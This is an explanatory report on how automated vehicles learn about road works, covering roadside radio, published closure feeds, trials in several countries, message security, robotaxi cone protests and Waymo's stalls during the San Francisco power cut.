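An AV travelling at 100 km/h needs 193 metres to stop gently, at 2 metres per second squared. If it is 1 kilometre from a lane that the crew is just closing, it must start braking after 807 metres, which it covers in 29 seconds. A message that takes 30 seconds arrives just too late for a gentle stop. The car could still brake harder, and its own sensors should have detected the cones by then, but the message would have contributed little. For a car 5 kilometres away, the same delay would be harmless.

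Workers and construction lorries need much more frequent position updates because they keep moving. A person walking at 1.5 metres a second covers 30 centimetres in a fifth of a second, so keeping a worker's reported position accurate to 30 centimetres would take about five updates a second, even if the satellite fix were perfect. Direct radio can manage that, since cars with V2X equipment commonly broadcast their position up to ten times a second. A report every five minutes is enough to tell a driver that people are working somewhere ahead, which was the Spanish protocol's original purpose.

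### Radio broadcasts from the roadside

Direct radio avoids the delay but gives the car less distance to act. If the range is 300 metres, a car at 100 km/h gets about 11 seconds' notice. That is enough for the gentle stop in the example above, with about 100 metres to spare, but usually too little to take a different exit. A server's warning can arrive in time for the exit but may not include a last-minute change. An AV would benefit from both, using the server to choose its route and the radio to correct the details as it approaches the work zone.

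Europe already has about 5,900 roadside units that broadcast safety messages to vehicles, according to IMPULSO Mobility's *La transformación digital de aquí a 2028* (2026), a summary of two European Commission reports. Its example is a trailer at a work zone that transmits a warning before the driver can see the first cone. Waymo's cars get through most work zones without such warnings, though IMPULSO Mobility says AVs will need them to drive in complete safety. The number of units installed is not evidence for that claim.

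Germany puts radios on warning trailers, the large boards with flashing arrows that maintenance crews park at the head of a closed lane. A trailer is in some ways a better place for a transmitter than a cone because it has room for a big battery and a high antenna. The crew also has to tow it into the right lane anyway, so reporting the closure adds little work. The standard European message for road works can also include the closed lanes and a temporary speed limit. But the trailer marks only the start of the closure, so the car still has to find the line of cones beyond it.

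Incompatible radios hinder wider use. Europe's roadside units mostly use ITS-G5, which is related to wifi, while recent American projects use C-V2X, which developed from mobile phone technology. A receiver built for one cannot read messages from the other. A road authority therefore has to choose a system before it knows which one car makers will install, and a car maker has little reason to install a receiver where few roads have transmitters. Receivers also check a digital signature on each message to establish who sent it, but a message from a genuine sender can still contain wrong information about the road.

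### An American trial with a complete temporary map

In December 2025, the Federal Highway Administration, the US government's road agency, published results from a trial in which the car received much more information than a single location. The trial used a two-lane road with one lane closed, so traffic in both directions had to take turns in the other. A temporary traffic light on a fixed timer controlled the open lane, a job often done by a worker with a sign.

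The trial began when a person drew the road works in an online tool, marking the closed lane and the location of the workers. The tool used WZDx, the Work Zone Data Exchange, a common US format in which road agencies publish data on road works. A server regularly retrieved data on all current works from the tool and created messages describing the temporary lanes and speed limit for each one.

As the car approached, it sent a request by radio to a roadside unit, which passed it to the server and relayed the reply. The car then changed its stored map to match. The traffic light also sent its current colour and the time of its next change through the roadside unit. The server's reply included an identifier for the light, so the car could tell which signal applied to its lane. The car then stopped at the line or carried on, and followed the temporary lane past the works.

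Evaluators from the Volpe Center, the US transport department's research centre, checked whether the car responded correctly to the light, followed the lane given in the messages, and kept to the speed limits of 20 miles an hour on the approach and 15 in the work zone. The equipment exchanged information correctly in every run, and the car responded properly to the signals and got through the work zone.

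This is good evidence that an AV can replace part of its map with a layout received by radio and then follow that layout. The test criteria did not include a comparison with the same car driving without messages, so the trial does not measure how much the messages helped. The low speeds also made the driving easier. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 65 miles an hour needs about 19 times as far to brake as one at 15. The agency listed mobile-network connections, C-V2X and large-scale simulation as subjects for future research.

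The exchange did not involve connected cones. The car got the layout from a person's drawing, and the trial did not test what would happen if a crew placed the cones 2 metres from the planned line. The traffic light also meant that the car did not have to interpret a worker's gestures, much as Ng and Lin had proposed.

Replacing the map could also help with the second fault in Waymo's recall, where a car enters a closed lane to avoid another hazard. If the map no longer contains the lane, the planning software is less likely to choose it as an escape route. Engineers would still have to decide how strictly to keep cars out of the lane, since it may be the safest place to go in an emergency.

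### Virginia's cones and vests

Researchers at Virginia Tech built a system that tracks the workers as well as the cones. It grew out of an earlier project on a vest that locates its wearer, predicts collisions with passing vehicles and alerts workers who are about to leave the safe area. A follow-up project ran from March 2021 to August 2022 with $287,472 in funding, according to *Smart Work Zone System*, a page from Safe-D, the university research programme that paid for it.

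The follow-up aimed to make the vest simpler, tougher and cheaper, and added a cone and a base station. According to the project's final report, *Smart Work Zone System* (2022), the cone helps to define the boundary of the safe area automatically and makes the link between the vests and the base station more reliable. The base station calculates the alerts on site, sends the workers' positions to a server over 4G, and can connect to a roadside unit that broadcasts to vehicles. A tablet app lets the crew design the layout and supply it to public data feeds.

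The vest is the most interesting part for an AV because it could help with prediction as well as perception. Its broadcast could reveal a person hidden behind a lorry, and successive positions would show which way the person was walking but wouldn't warn of a sudden turn.

Accuracy is again the difficulty, because road workers often stand within 2 metres of moving traffic. With an error of 5 metres, the system could not distinguish a worker behind the cones from one in the path of a car. It would have to sound the alarm for both or for neither, and workers soon ignore an alarm that goes off all day. AVs that braked for every doubtful position would also cause problems on a freeway.

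The team showed the system to Virginia's transport department in Wise County and Vienna, Virginia, in 2022, after several other demonstrations in 2021. These can establish that the vests, cones and base station work together. To judge the alerts, a road authority would also need to know how many real dangers the system misses and how many false alarms it gives in an ordinary week of work.

### Pennsylvania's 17 layouts

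Pennsylvania's project is larger and comes closer to measuring what the messages add. The state's transport department, PennDOT, received $8,409,444 from the federal government to study AVs in work zones. According to PennDOT's *Automated Driving System (ADS) Demonstration Project*, the team chose 17 common work-zone layouts on city, suburban and rural roads, and planned to test all of them in simulation and on a test track, and at least three on public roads.

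The team is testing three ways to help the car. Radio equipment on cones, workers and construction vehicles reports their positions. Special coatings on road markings and work-zone objects make them easier for the car's sensors to detect. A mapping vehicle from Pennsylvania State University surveys the finished work zone in detail, so an automated car from Carnegie Mellon University can load the new map before driving through. The project's wiki, Penn State Intelligent Vehicles and Systems Group's *Welcome to Safe Integration of Automated Vehicles into Work Zones Project!* (2022), also lists work on calibrating satellite positions with fixed reference stations, a method surveyors use to remove shared errors.

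Unlike the other measures, the coatings need no radio, server or software standard. Any car with suitable sensors could benefit, and human drivers might too if the coating also made the cones easier to see. The coatings would not help a car that had to choose another route before the roadworks came into view.

USDOT's *PennDOT Tests Safe the Integration of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* describes closed-track tests of two layouts. In one, a temporary closure made the car shift over two lanes. In the other, traffic in both directions shared a stretch of road controlled by a traffic light, much like in the Federal Highway Administration's trial. The team tested both layouts with and without C-V2X radio messages, aiming for the car to drive as safely as an attentive person. Comparing the runs should show what the messages contribute, provided the car had the same map and coatings each time. USDOT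 calls the tests a milestone but gives no figures for the difference.

USDOT wrote its account before the road tests and the final evaluation had taken place. PennDOT planned one test each in a built-up area, on a limited-access road such as a freeway, and at a work zone that moves along the road. Moving work zones will be the hardest for the mapping vehicle, because a survey is out of date as soon as the crew moves on. In these zones, the car will need the crew's equipment to send its position as it moves, accurately enough to show which lane the equipment is in.

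## Published road-closure data

Road agencies know about most lane closures in advance, because contractors usually need permission to close a lane. If an agency publishes its list of closures in a form that software can read, an AV operator can route its cars around them without anyone needing to buy connected traffic cones.

Such a list can be wrong because it records planned work, which may differ from what happens. The National Academies' *Uses of Smart Work Zone Devices for Work Zone Data Feeds* (2025) gives the example of a plan for a 10-mile work zone, active from 11 pm to 6 am for three weeks. On a particular night, the crew may work on only 3 of those miles and finish at 6:30 am. A car that followed the plan would avoid 7 miles of open road all night, and at 6:15 am it could drive into roadwork that was scheduled to end at 6.

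### What a closure record contains

Each American agency used to describe closures in its own way, which made the data expensive for car makers and navigation companies to use. Agencies can now choose to use a common format, WZDx. U.S. DOT's *Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx)* describes the format's purpose as getting work-zone data into vehicles to help both automated driving systems and human drivers. In January 2021 the department gave about $2.4 million to 13 projects in 13 states to produce consistent feeds.

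The format covers work zone feeds, in which an agency publishes its closures, and device feeds, in which equipment makers report the position and status of their cones, arrow boards and other devices, mainly to the agency. An AV operator needs the work zone feed most. The table shows one work zone record for an invented closure, written in plain words instead of code.

| Part of the record | Invented entry |
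|---|---|
| Road and direction | Highway 12, eastbound |
| Position | A line along the road from exit 4 to exit 6; both ends estimated |
| Times | 10 pm on 14 October to 5 am on 15 October; both estimated |
| Lanes | Left lane open, right lane closed, ramp at exit 5 closed |
| Speed limit | 45 miles an hour |
| Workers | Present; medium confidence |
| Last updated | 3.10 pm on 13 October |

For a passenger going to an address near exit 5, the AV's route planner would use exit 4 or 6 instead. If the passenger were going farther east, the car could stay on the highway and move into the left lane early, or the operator could keep it off that stretch until morning.

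A value is labelled "estimated" if it came from a person or a plan, and "verified" if it came from a device with satellite positioning. Neither label gives the size of the error, and a verified position can still be inaccurate. *Are Work Zones and Connected Automated Vehicles Ready for a Harmonious Coexistence?* (2021), a review of research, cites an accuracy of plus or minus 50 feet (about 15 metres, or four lanes) for connected arrow boards in Iowa.

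Version 4.0 of the format, released in December 2021, added the entry on workers. An agency can use it to state how confident it is that workers are present, according to the Federal Highway Administration's page *Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx)*. The same version lets an agency describe the road as a whole when it has no details for each lane, so a record may warn of a closure without identifying the closed lane.

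The Connected Work Zones (CWZ) standard, which the Institute of Transportation Engineers (ITE) published in the winter of 2024–25, is the successor to WZDx. It keeps most of the WZDx structure but no longer allows agencies to describe a closure only by its two end points. On a curving road, a straight line between those points can run across fields, and software then has to infer which road the agency meant.

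*Connected Work Zone Implementation Guide and Standard v01.00 Validation Report* (Insignares and Gonzales, 2026) describes January 2026 tests of two connected work zone (CWZ) feeds, one from Colorado's transport department and one from the equipment maker Ver-Mac. The testers connected a laptop to each feed. This kind of test can find missing or badly formatted entries, but it cannot establish whether a reported work zone exists on the road.

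### Coverage by state

The federal registry listed 40 active feeds in June 2026, according to the U.S. DOT Volpe Center's *Enhanced Work Zone Data Exchange Program Improves Roadway Safety* (2026). It had listed five in about early 2022. Counties, toll road operators and the National Park Service publish feeds as well as states, so the number of feeds is not the number of states. The table combines the publishers that the Volpe Center named in July 2026 with an undated list from U.S. DOT.

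| Coverage | States |
|---|---|
| Feed from the state's transport department | Colorado, Florida, Hawaii, Idaho, Illinois, Indiana, Iowa, Kentucky, Maryland, Massachusetts, Michigan, Minnesota, Missouri, New Jersey, New Mexico, New York, North Carolina, Oklahoma, Oregon, Texas, Utah, Virginia, Washington, Wisconsin |
| Feed from a regional body, county or toll road only | Arizona (Maricopa County), California (San Francisco Bay Area), Pennsylvania (turnpike) |

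The count of 24 states is probably a minimum, since the two sources together list only 29 publishers. Colorado, Massachusetts and Illinois have already published feeds in the CWZ format.

Arizona and California, where Waymo's cars drove into closed freeways in April and May 2026, have only partial coverage in the table. Operators there may still have had data, since Maricopa County includes Phoenix and California also publishes its closures through its own portal. An operator that works in many states has to write and maintain separate software for each such portal, an expense WZDx was meant to remove.

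### How well the lists match the road

Researchers at Iowa State University compared published closures with data from connected arrow boards, which report their position and arrow whenever they are on. The boards resemble the ones on Germany's warning trailers. The Institute for Transportation's *Guidance for Incorporating Work Zone Data within Traffic Management Operations* (2024) covers 498,358 activations of these boards in 18 states between January 2023 and August 2024. For Iowa, Wisconsin and Colorado, the researchers also compared activations with the states' work zone feeds.

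In Iowa, where contractors have had to use connected boards since 2021, boards at work zones with estimated details came on an average of 139 minutes before the listed start time and half a mile before the listed starting point. For verified work zones, the averages were 290 minutes and almost a mile. The verified records were therefore not the more accurate ones, possibly because traffic operators had to link each board to a record by hand and did so mainly for long jobs. Few records were verified, and the share peaked at 1.7 per cent in May 2024.

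Only 31.1 per cent of boards in Iowa, 11.3 per cent in Wisconsin and 1.2 per cent in Colorado came on near a listed work zone. These figures overstate how many closures are missing from the lists, because some crews leave a board switched on in a depot, one job may use several boards, and 36 per cent of Iowa's activations were on local roads, which a state's list may not cover. The gap is still large enough that an operator should expect its cars to meet unlisted closures.

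An AV operator could allow for early starts by treating each road as closed for some hours before the listed time. Three hours would cover the average early start for Iowa's estimated work zones. But California's transport department, Caltrans, receives about 50,000 closure requests a month after screening. Adding three hours to each would mark roads as closed for up to 150,000 extra hours a month across the state, even though many of those roads would be open.

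Published closure lists go wrong mostly because people have to enter the closures by hand. The National Academies found that asking maintenance workers to report when and where they start has often failed because they are focused on the road work. Short jobs are the hardest to record. The Star Tribune reported in *Smart Arrow Boards could announce short-term lane closures on Minnesota roads* that replacing a sign or repairing a guardrail may block a lane for only an hour, and the lane had often reopened before anyone entered the closure in the state's system. In Virginia, staff have to enter the same closure in two systems, according to VTRC's *Improving the Quality and Useability of Planned and Active Work Zone Data*, a project due to finish in February 2028.

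### Combining plans with arrow boards

An arrow board can correct the planned details of a closure without extra work for the crew, who have to switch it on anyway. Colorado already combines plans with data from devices. In ITE's *Connected Work Zone Verification and Validation Survey Results*, a survey from late 2025, the state's transport department said that most of its records begin as planned events entered by staff at the traffic management centre. Its software then looks for devices that seem to belong to each event. It uses arrow boards to correct the locations of fixed closures, and tracked construction vehicles to correct those of moving ones. If an arrow board is still on when the planned hours end, the software keeps the closure in the feed.

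Suppose the Highway 12 crew in the invented example switches on its arrow board at 9.20 pm, half a mile before exit 4. Software like Colorado's could move the start of the closure to the board's position. If the crew worked past the planned 5 am finish, the record would stay active until they switched the board off. The software would still have to get the location of the closure's end from the plan.

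Colorado has no direct link between a device and a work zone, so its software infers the match from location, time and other properties of the device. The department told ITE that this added "a lot of complexity and uncertainty". One reason is that a device is often near several roads. Iowa State researchers found more than one road within 500 feet of an arrow board in 89 per cent of cases, counting side roads and the opposite carriageway. When they searched only within 25 feet, they usually found a single road if they found any, but 59 per cent of boards had no road that close.

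Matching times is just as hard. Wisconsin's transport department considered linking a board to a planned closure only if the board came on within 30 to 60 minutes of the listed hours. A board that came on as early as Iowa's average would fall outside that window, so the system would not correct the plan. If no listed work zone lies within 500 metres of an active board, Minnesota's system creates one from the board's position. This seems the safer rule for AVs, although a board left on in a depot could produce a false closure.

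The ITE survey is weak evidence about the whole country because only six organisations replied, and three of them were private companies. The other three were public agencies from Colorado, California and Florida. Colorado typically has about 150 work zones in place at once. It said that only a limited number of them had connected devices and that it could not detect workers in real time. An entry there such as "workers present" could therefore only be a forecast.

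Caltrans reported that its feed is updated within one or two minutes of a change to the closure record. That doesn't include the time between a worker moving the cones and a colleague recording the move. Florida's contractors use a notification system to report when they close and reopen a lane. The state's operators also check closures by camera, which works well on freeways but less well on other main roads, where Florida has less equipment.

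### California's memo and study

In memo 003 of its 2026 series to the industry, *Caltrans Commercial Wholesale Web Portal2*, the California Department of Motor Vehicles encouraged manufacturers to access information from Caltrans's portal. The portal provides lane-closure reports, highway patrol incidents, delays, winter restrictions and links to live traffic cameras.

The memo "encouraged" manufacturers but did not require them to download the data or show that their cars changed course because of it. It took effect "immediately" but has no issue date, so it may have come before or after Waymo's cars entered the closed freeways. Since its freeway ban in November, the department has demanded proof of what the cars can detect and how they respond, which a manufacturer could not provide just by subscribing to a list of closures.

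In March 2025, Caltrans began studying whether standardised data make cars safer in work zones, and it expects to finish on 30 April 2027. According to Caltrans' *Effect of Using Standardized Work Zone Data to Improve Work Zone Safety* (2026), the researchers will compare human drivers and AVs in and around work zones before and after they receive the data. They plan to send the data both over the mobile network and by direct radio. The Federal Highway Administration's trial of temporary maps did not include this comparison.

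By May 2026 the team was still preparing. It had signed an agreement with Toyota's InfoTech Lab in March and was working to put the data into Toyota's engineering vehicles. On a test track in Richmond, California, it had found that connected barrels reported their positions to within 50 centimetres, a tenth of the error allowed by Spain's 2022 protocol for cones. That is accurate enough to identify the closed lane in most layouts, but not for a car to steer by the barrels alone.

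### Spain's duty to report

Spain's new reporting rules, set by BOE's *Real Decreto 450/2026* (2026), go further than California's memo because they are compulsory. The decree of 3 June amended the country's traffic regulations to implement a European directive. It requires authorities to notify the national access point of the closures they approve, and it requires electronic notice at the moment works actually start and end. The notice of actual times addresses the main fault of a planned list, which is that crews start early and finish late.

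The duty to publish data on road closures, lane closures and road works applies first to the core of the trans-European road network. The decree's deadline for those roads was the end of 2025, which had already passed when the decree appeared. The deadline for the rest of the network is the end of 2026. The decree gives the DGT up to 24 months, until June 2028, to publish its requirements for exchanging data with the access point, so authorities may for a time have a duty to report before they have the final technical rules for doing it.

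The decree creates no new rule on responsibility for the data. It refers claims about intelligent transport services to Spain's existing consumer-protection law and leaves the law on motor liability and insurance unchanged. If a contractor forgets to report a closure and an AV drives into it, the decree does not specify how the contractor, the road authority and the AV operator should share the cost, so a court would have to decide under laws that predate the data service. An operator would be unwise to treat the access point as a guarantee that a road is open.

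### What a list could have prevented at Waymo

A planned-closure list is best suited to events like the six in Phoenix in April 2026, where the works were "pre-planned", according to the filing published by NHTSA. The cars failed to recognise the closure signs, but this would not have mattered if they had used a record that identified the right ramp and the right night. The six events are good evidence for the value of such a list, provided that the closures were on one and the hours were roughly right.

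The seven Bay Area events in May were different because the freeway itself was still open. A record could have warned the software of a closed lane, but it would not have contained the positions of the cones. *V2I Work Zone Geometry Reconstruction with Pose-Conditioned UWB Range Denoising* (2026) points out that static feeds do not provide the layout that a passing vehicle observes.

If the lane closures involved in the May events had been published, Waymo could have prevented those events by keeping its cars off any freeway with a listed closure. The filing does not state whether they had been. Avoiding these freeways would also have reduced service considerably. The 50,000 monthly requests in California come to nearly 1,700 a day, and on many nights the affected freeways would include the ones that passengers most wanted to use.

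A published list of closures is least useful when the crew changes the layout during the night. If the Highway 12 crew finished the right lane at 1 am and moved its cones to the left lane, the list would still show the right lane closed at 2 am unless someone had updated it. The agency's software could detect the change when the crew reversed the arrow board, but only if it read the arrow's direction as well as the board's position. Otherwise, an AV approaching at 2 am would have to detect the new layout with its own sensors.

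## Missing, wrong and forged messages

Any system for reporting road works will sometimes miss a closure or report one that isn't there. The harm depends on how well the AV drives without the report. Engineers disagree about how much developers should let their cars rely on changes to the road.

### Templeton's rule and the replies to it

In *Rodney Brooks on Pedestrian Interaction, Andrew Ng on Infrastructure*, Brad Templeton argues against counting on changed roads, a rule he calls the "first law of robocars". He says a car that needs altered roads to drive safely can go only where they exist, which would confine it to a limited area for a very long time. Its developer also has to wait for other people to act, and cities are slow. In June 2016 Highways Magazine quoted Templeton, then a consultant to Google's driverless-car project, as expecting such changes to move at a "snail's pace".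 A witness told Canada's parliament that manufacturers were planning for roads to stay as they are because the witness's own city "can't fix its potholes" (openparliament.ca).

Templeton also thinks people are wrong to see public works as more predictable than advances in software, because competing teams of developers tend to solve problems faster than people expect. In his example, installing large numbers of roadside sensors seemed the clear, if expensive, way to measure traffic until drivers downloaded Waze, a navigation app that gathers the same information from their phones.

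A reader replied under the post that very small changes to roads could save an enormous amount of AI research. The reader argued that the last fraction of human-like ability will eventually cost more than rebuilding the few roads that still cause trouble, and that the changes made for ordinary cars between 1925 and 1975 were far larger than anything AVs would need. Templeton answered that even tiny changes take decades to become universal, and that mapping a road is always cheaper than altering it. Market Urbanism's *Cities Should Not Design for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) quotes another defender of smart roads, Brent Skorup, who thought roadside sensors would reduce the computing load on cars by leaving them fewer snap decisions to make.

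The two sides come closest to agreeing on road works. Templeton distinguished physical changes, which need bureaucracy and public money, from "virtual infrastructure" such as a shared database. He suggested that crews log each site in a phone app, and that old phones left in construction machines report any machine that stopped on a road for long, which would also detect emergency repairs. Car companies could pay for the app and even the phones. The city would only have to pass a law and add a line to the crew's checklist. But Templeton still expected cars to detect the cones and machines themselves.

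That condition limits how much engineering the messages can save. Developers save work only if they leave some ability out of the car because the road supplies it. Otherwise, the messages may make the car safer, but its sensors and software still have to do everything they did before.

### Extra warning and dependence

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose an AV without messages fails to recognise 1 closure in 10,000, and messages cover 80 per cent of closures, including 80 per cent of those the car would miss. The car then misses a closure only when its own software fails and no message arrives, which happens at 1 closure in 50,000.

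Now suppose the developer comes to rely on the messages and moves its engineers to other problems, and the car's own miss rate rises to 1 in 100. With the same messages, the car misses 1 closure in 500, which is 20 times as many as the original car missed without messages. The messages would have to cover 99 per cent of closures to bring the miss rate back to 1 in 10,000. Iowa's published closures matched fewer than a third of its active arrow boards, so even 80 per cent coverage is optimistic for now.

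Both results assume that the car's errors and the gaps in the messages are independent, which is doubtful. Short jobs, for example, tend to be harder for the car to recognise and for agencies to record. The middle column of the table assumes that messages still cover 80 per cent of all closures but only 20 per cent of those the car would miss. The last column gives the rates when the whole message system is down.

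| The car's own miss rate | Independent failures | Correlated failures | No messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 12,500 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 125 | 1 in 100 |

In the correlated case, the messages prevent only a fifth of the careful car's misses instead of four-fifths. A fleet that passes 10,000 work zones a day, roughly the number Waymo gave for its own cars, would miss about one closure during a day-long server failure if its cars could manage without messages, and about 100 if they had come to depend on them.

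A developer can make a car dependent on closure messages without intending to. If engineers train a neural network on both camera images and closure messages, and the messages are nearly always right, the network may learn to give the cameras little weight. Tests with the messages switched on would not reveal the problem. Engineers can reduce the risk by randomly withholding messages during training, and can measure it by testing the car without messages. A regulator could require the car to pass that test before allowing it on the road.

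iMOVE Australia (2023) compared connected and unconnected AVs at road works, which gives some idea of what messages add when an AV doesn't depend on them. Connected AVs completed a much larger share of their lane changes successfully and moved out of a closing lane earlier. The messages did not change the likelihood of crashes or near crashes, and both groups kept to the speed limit equally well. The researchers expected the advantage to shrink if both groups used the assumptions in a newer standard for safety models. The result suggests that messages make driving smoother more than they prevent crashes, although a study of ordinary road works might not capture rare failures like Waymo's.

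In a report for Europe's national road authorities, *Handling of trust and security in digital road infrastructure*, Khastgir and Dodoiu (2025) distinguish "trust in" data from "trust with" data. Trust in a closure feed is confidence that its entries are correct. A user can be trusted with the feed if they know its limits and allow for them. A very accurate feed may encourage developers to stop allowing for its errors.

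### When a report is missing or wrong

If a worker forgets to switch on a connected cone, the car receives nothing and has to recognise the closure as it would any other. It must therefore never treat the absence of a message as evidence that a road is open. A car with good perception loses only some advance notice, but one that depends on messages may drive into the works. The first AV to detect the unreported cones can reduce the risk to the rest of its fleet by sending out their location.

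A cone left on after the crew has gone home causes the opposite error. Suppose it marks a ramp as closed for eight hours overnight, when 30 robotaxis an hour would have used it, and each detour takes four minutes. The 240 cars lose 16 hours in total, but nobody is in danger. If this happened often, engineers would have good reason to give the messages less weight, which would make real warnings less effective. A car that passes the ramp and finds it clear should report this so that the server can prompt the contractor to check.

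If the server instead deletes a closure automatically when the cone stops reporting, it may delete one that is still in force. The crew may have switched the cone off, but its battery may also have died, a lorry may have crushed it or it may have lost its mobile signal. It is safer to require the crew to send an explicit message when the work ends. If the reports stop without one, the server marks the closure as unconfirmed, and cars continue to avoid it or approach it slowly until someone checks. This causes more needless detours, but a delay of minutes is better than a car entering live road works, where it could kill someone.

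A message with the wrong position can be more dangerous than no message. A position error of a few metres, or a worker's mistake on a tablet, may mark the wrong lane as closed. If the crew is working in the right lane but the message marks the left lane as closed, a car that merges early in response will move into the lane with the workers. The car should slow down when it receives the message but choose its lane only after its sensors have found the cones or an arrow board. If the message conflicts with what the sensors detect, the car should rely on the sensors.

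When a car receives a false closure report, it should mainly avoid overreacting. If it brakes hard for cones that aren't there, the car behind could hit it. It should slow gently and look for the works along the reported stretch. If it finds nothing, it should continue and report the discrepancy. It can't make this check when choosing a route from several miles away, so some cars will take unnecessary detours. One false report can also send a whole fleet down the same side street, a problem that grows with the number of AVs.

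A false report that a closed road has reopened is worse, because a car that acted on it would approach the works at full speed. One safeguard is to let messages make a car drive more cautiously, but never less cautiously. But under a strict version of this rule, a car could not follow a received map, as in the Federal Highway Administration's trial, if the temporary lane crossed to the side that normally carries oncoming traffic. A looser version could allow this if the car's own sensors detected cones and a traffic light where the map showed them.

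### What a signature proves

Digital signatures let a car reject most forged messages. Each authorised cone or roadside unit holds a secret number, its private key, which it uses to calculate a signature from each message. A car can check the signature with a matching public key, which need not be secret. If somebody changes "right lane closed" to "left lane closed" on the way, the signature no longer matches, and nobody without the private key can feasibly calculate one that does.

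The car must also verify whose key it is. An authority issues a certificate, a signed electronic document that ties the public key to a sender and lists what that sender may do. A maintenance contractor's certificate might permit road-works warnings but not commands to traffic lights. The authority has its own certificate from a higher authority, and the chain ends at a root authority whose public key is already stored in the car. The car follows the chain, checks the signature and permissions, and rejects the message if it is too old or comes from an implausible place. The age check makes the car reject a genuine warning that somebody has recorded and broadcast again a week later.

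Walker and Lockhart (2025) report in *Trusted Integrity and Authenticity for Road Applications (TIARA)* that Europe has a common root authority with more than 40 organisations connected to it. They found that Austria, Germany and France had made notable progress in setting up certificate systems, while several other countries were running small pilots that focused more on whether services worked than on whether they were secure. Road authorities struggle to find specialists to run such a system and will probably hire outside companies. Walker and Lockhart also list errors familiar from other industries, including weak keys, poorly protected private keys and certificates that stay valid for too long.

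Short-lived certificates limit the harm from a stolen device. If a cone needs a new certificate every week, the authority can refuse to issue one to a missing cone. Cars will then reject the cone's messages once its current certificate expires, without checking a list of stolen equipment. Vehicles also change certificates regularly for privacy, since a permanent certificate would let anyone with a receiver track the car.

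A valid signature proves only that the holder of a particular key sent the message and that nobody has altered it since. The message may still be false. A connected cone forgotten in a depot sends properly signed warnings, and so does one whose faulty satellite receiver gives the wrong location. A dishonest employee with a valid account can sign a closure that doesn't exist. An attacker may find it easier to steal a device or a password than to break the cryptography, and can block messages without doing either by jamming the radio.

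These problems call for checks on the content of messages. A server can compare a report with the contractor's permit and with data from other devices at the site, and hold back a sudden batch of closures from one account until a person has looked at them. Data from passing cars can also confirm or contradict the report. The checks are most useful when their sources fail for different reasons. Two cones that get their positions from the same satellites may share an error, but a camera that can see the cones gives largely independent evidence.

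### Cones placed by protesters

In San Francisco in 2023, an anonymous protest group called Safe Street Rebel stopped driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The cars switched on their hazard lights and stayed where they were until somebody removed the cones. LAist reported dozens of such incidents over a few months. Fortune (2023) reported that the group's video told people to place the cone gently and make sure the car was empty. The group promoted a "Week of Cone" before the California Public Utilities Commission voted on letting Waymo and Cruise expand.

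The protesters complained that robotaxis blocked buses and emergency vehicles. KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* reports that they also thought the cars took resources from public transport, and that Waymo called their actions "vandalism". A Mission Local reporter who followed the group one night watched it stop a Waymo and a Cruise on the same street within 45 minutes. The group had found that company staff could arrive in as little as ten minutes. Protesters could therefore use a cone and a few seconds of effort to force a staff visit and possibly block a lane until staff arrived.

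Templeton had expected people to take advantage of cautious cars. He thought the cars' video would deter them, because police could eventually identify someone who did it 40 or 100 times. But the protesters LAist described wore masks and left on electric bikes.

A cone on the bonnet is easy to distinguish from a lane closure, and a car with an unexplained object on it has good reason to stop and call for help. A false row of cones across a street would be harder to deal with. A car can't safely ignore cones that don't send a signed message, because nearly all genuine cones are unconnected today and even a connected one can have a flat battery. If it did, it would sooner or later drive into a real work zone. It has to obey the cones first, then use remote assistance or the road authority's records to find out whether they belong there. Protesters can exploit that caution, but removing it would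 put road workers at risk.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars sometimes asked remote assistance to confirm that it was safe to cross, and waited for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

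In a later filing, Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars had no notable trouble during the first hours. At about 5 pm the number of requests rose far above normal, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for an answer. The company suspended rides at about 5.55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96 per cent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The count includes stops in ordinary congestion, so it overstates how often cars froze at unlit traffic lights.

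SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that figure appears to count stops rather than cars. It also reported that people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times, and that at least three cars hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold.

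The delays grew quickly because a queue keeps lengthening while requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. To use invented numbers, if remote staff can answer ten requests a minute, they keep up when nine arrive each minute, but when 12 arrive the backlog grows by two a minute. After half an hour, 60 cars are waiting and a new request takes six minutes to reach the front. Meanwhile, the stationary cars hold up traffic, which can produce further requests. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. That is difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent.

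The power cut is an extreme case of correlated failure. A single fire disabled the traffic lights and created more work than the remote staff could handle, though the lights and the staff had both been dependable on ordinary days. Connected traffic lights might not have helped, because without backup power their radios would have failed too. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wants regulators to require proof that AVs could cope with an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). An earthquake could damage roads and the mobile network as well as the lights.

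As a remedy, Waymo can now send its cars a message that marks a region as blacked out. In *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026), Waymo's Chinmay Jain says that cars at dark lights then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". The company has also set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about failed signals.

The new message makes the car less cautious, so a mistake in it could be dangerous. If Waymo marked too large a region, the car might mistake a working red light that looked dark in low sun for one of the failed ones and treat it as a four-way stop. The risk is smaller if the car must detect that the light is dark, ideally in several images, before the message has any effect. A car that has never received the message should still be able to cross eventually without help.

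### Liability for a wrong message

Few courts have had to decide who pays when an AV acts on a wrong public message. *Liability*, an older guide from PIARC (the World Road Association), considers a driver who crashes on ice and blames the road authority for not warning of it. The claim would normally fail, because courts expect drivers to watch the road and the weather. The guide suggests that liability may move to the providers of systems and information once those systems control the vehicle and no human could intervene in time.

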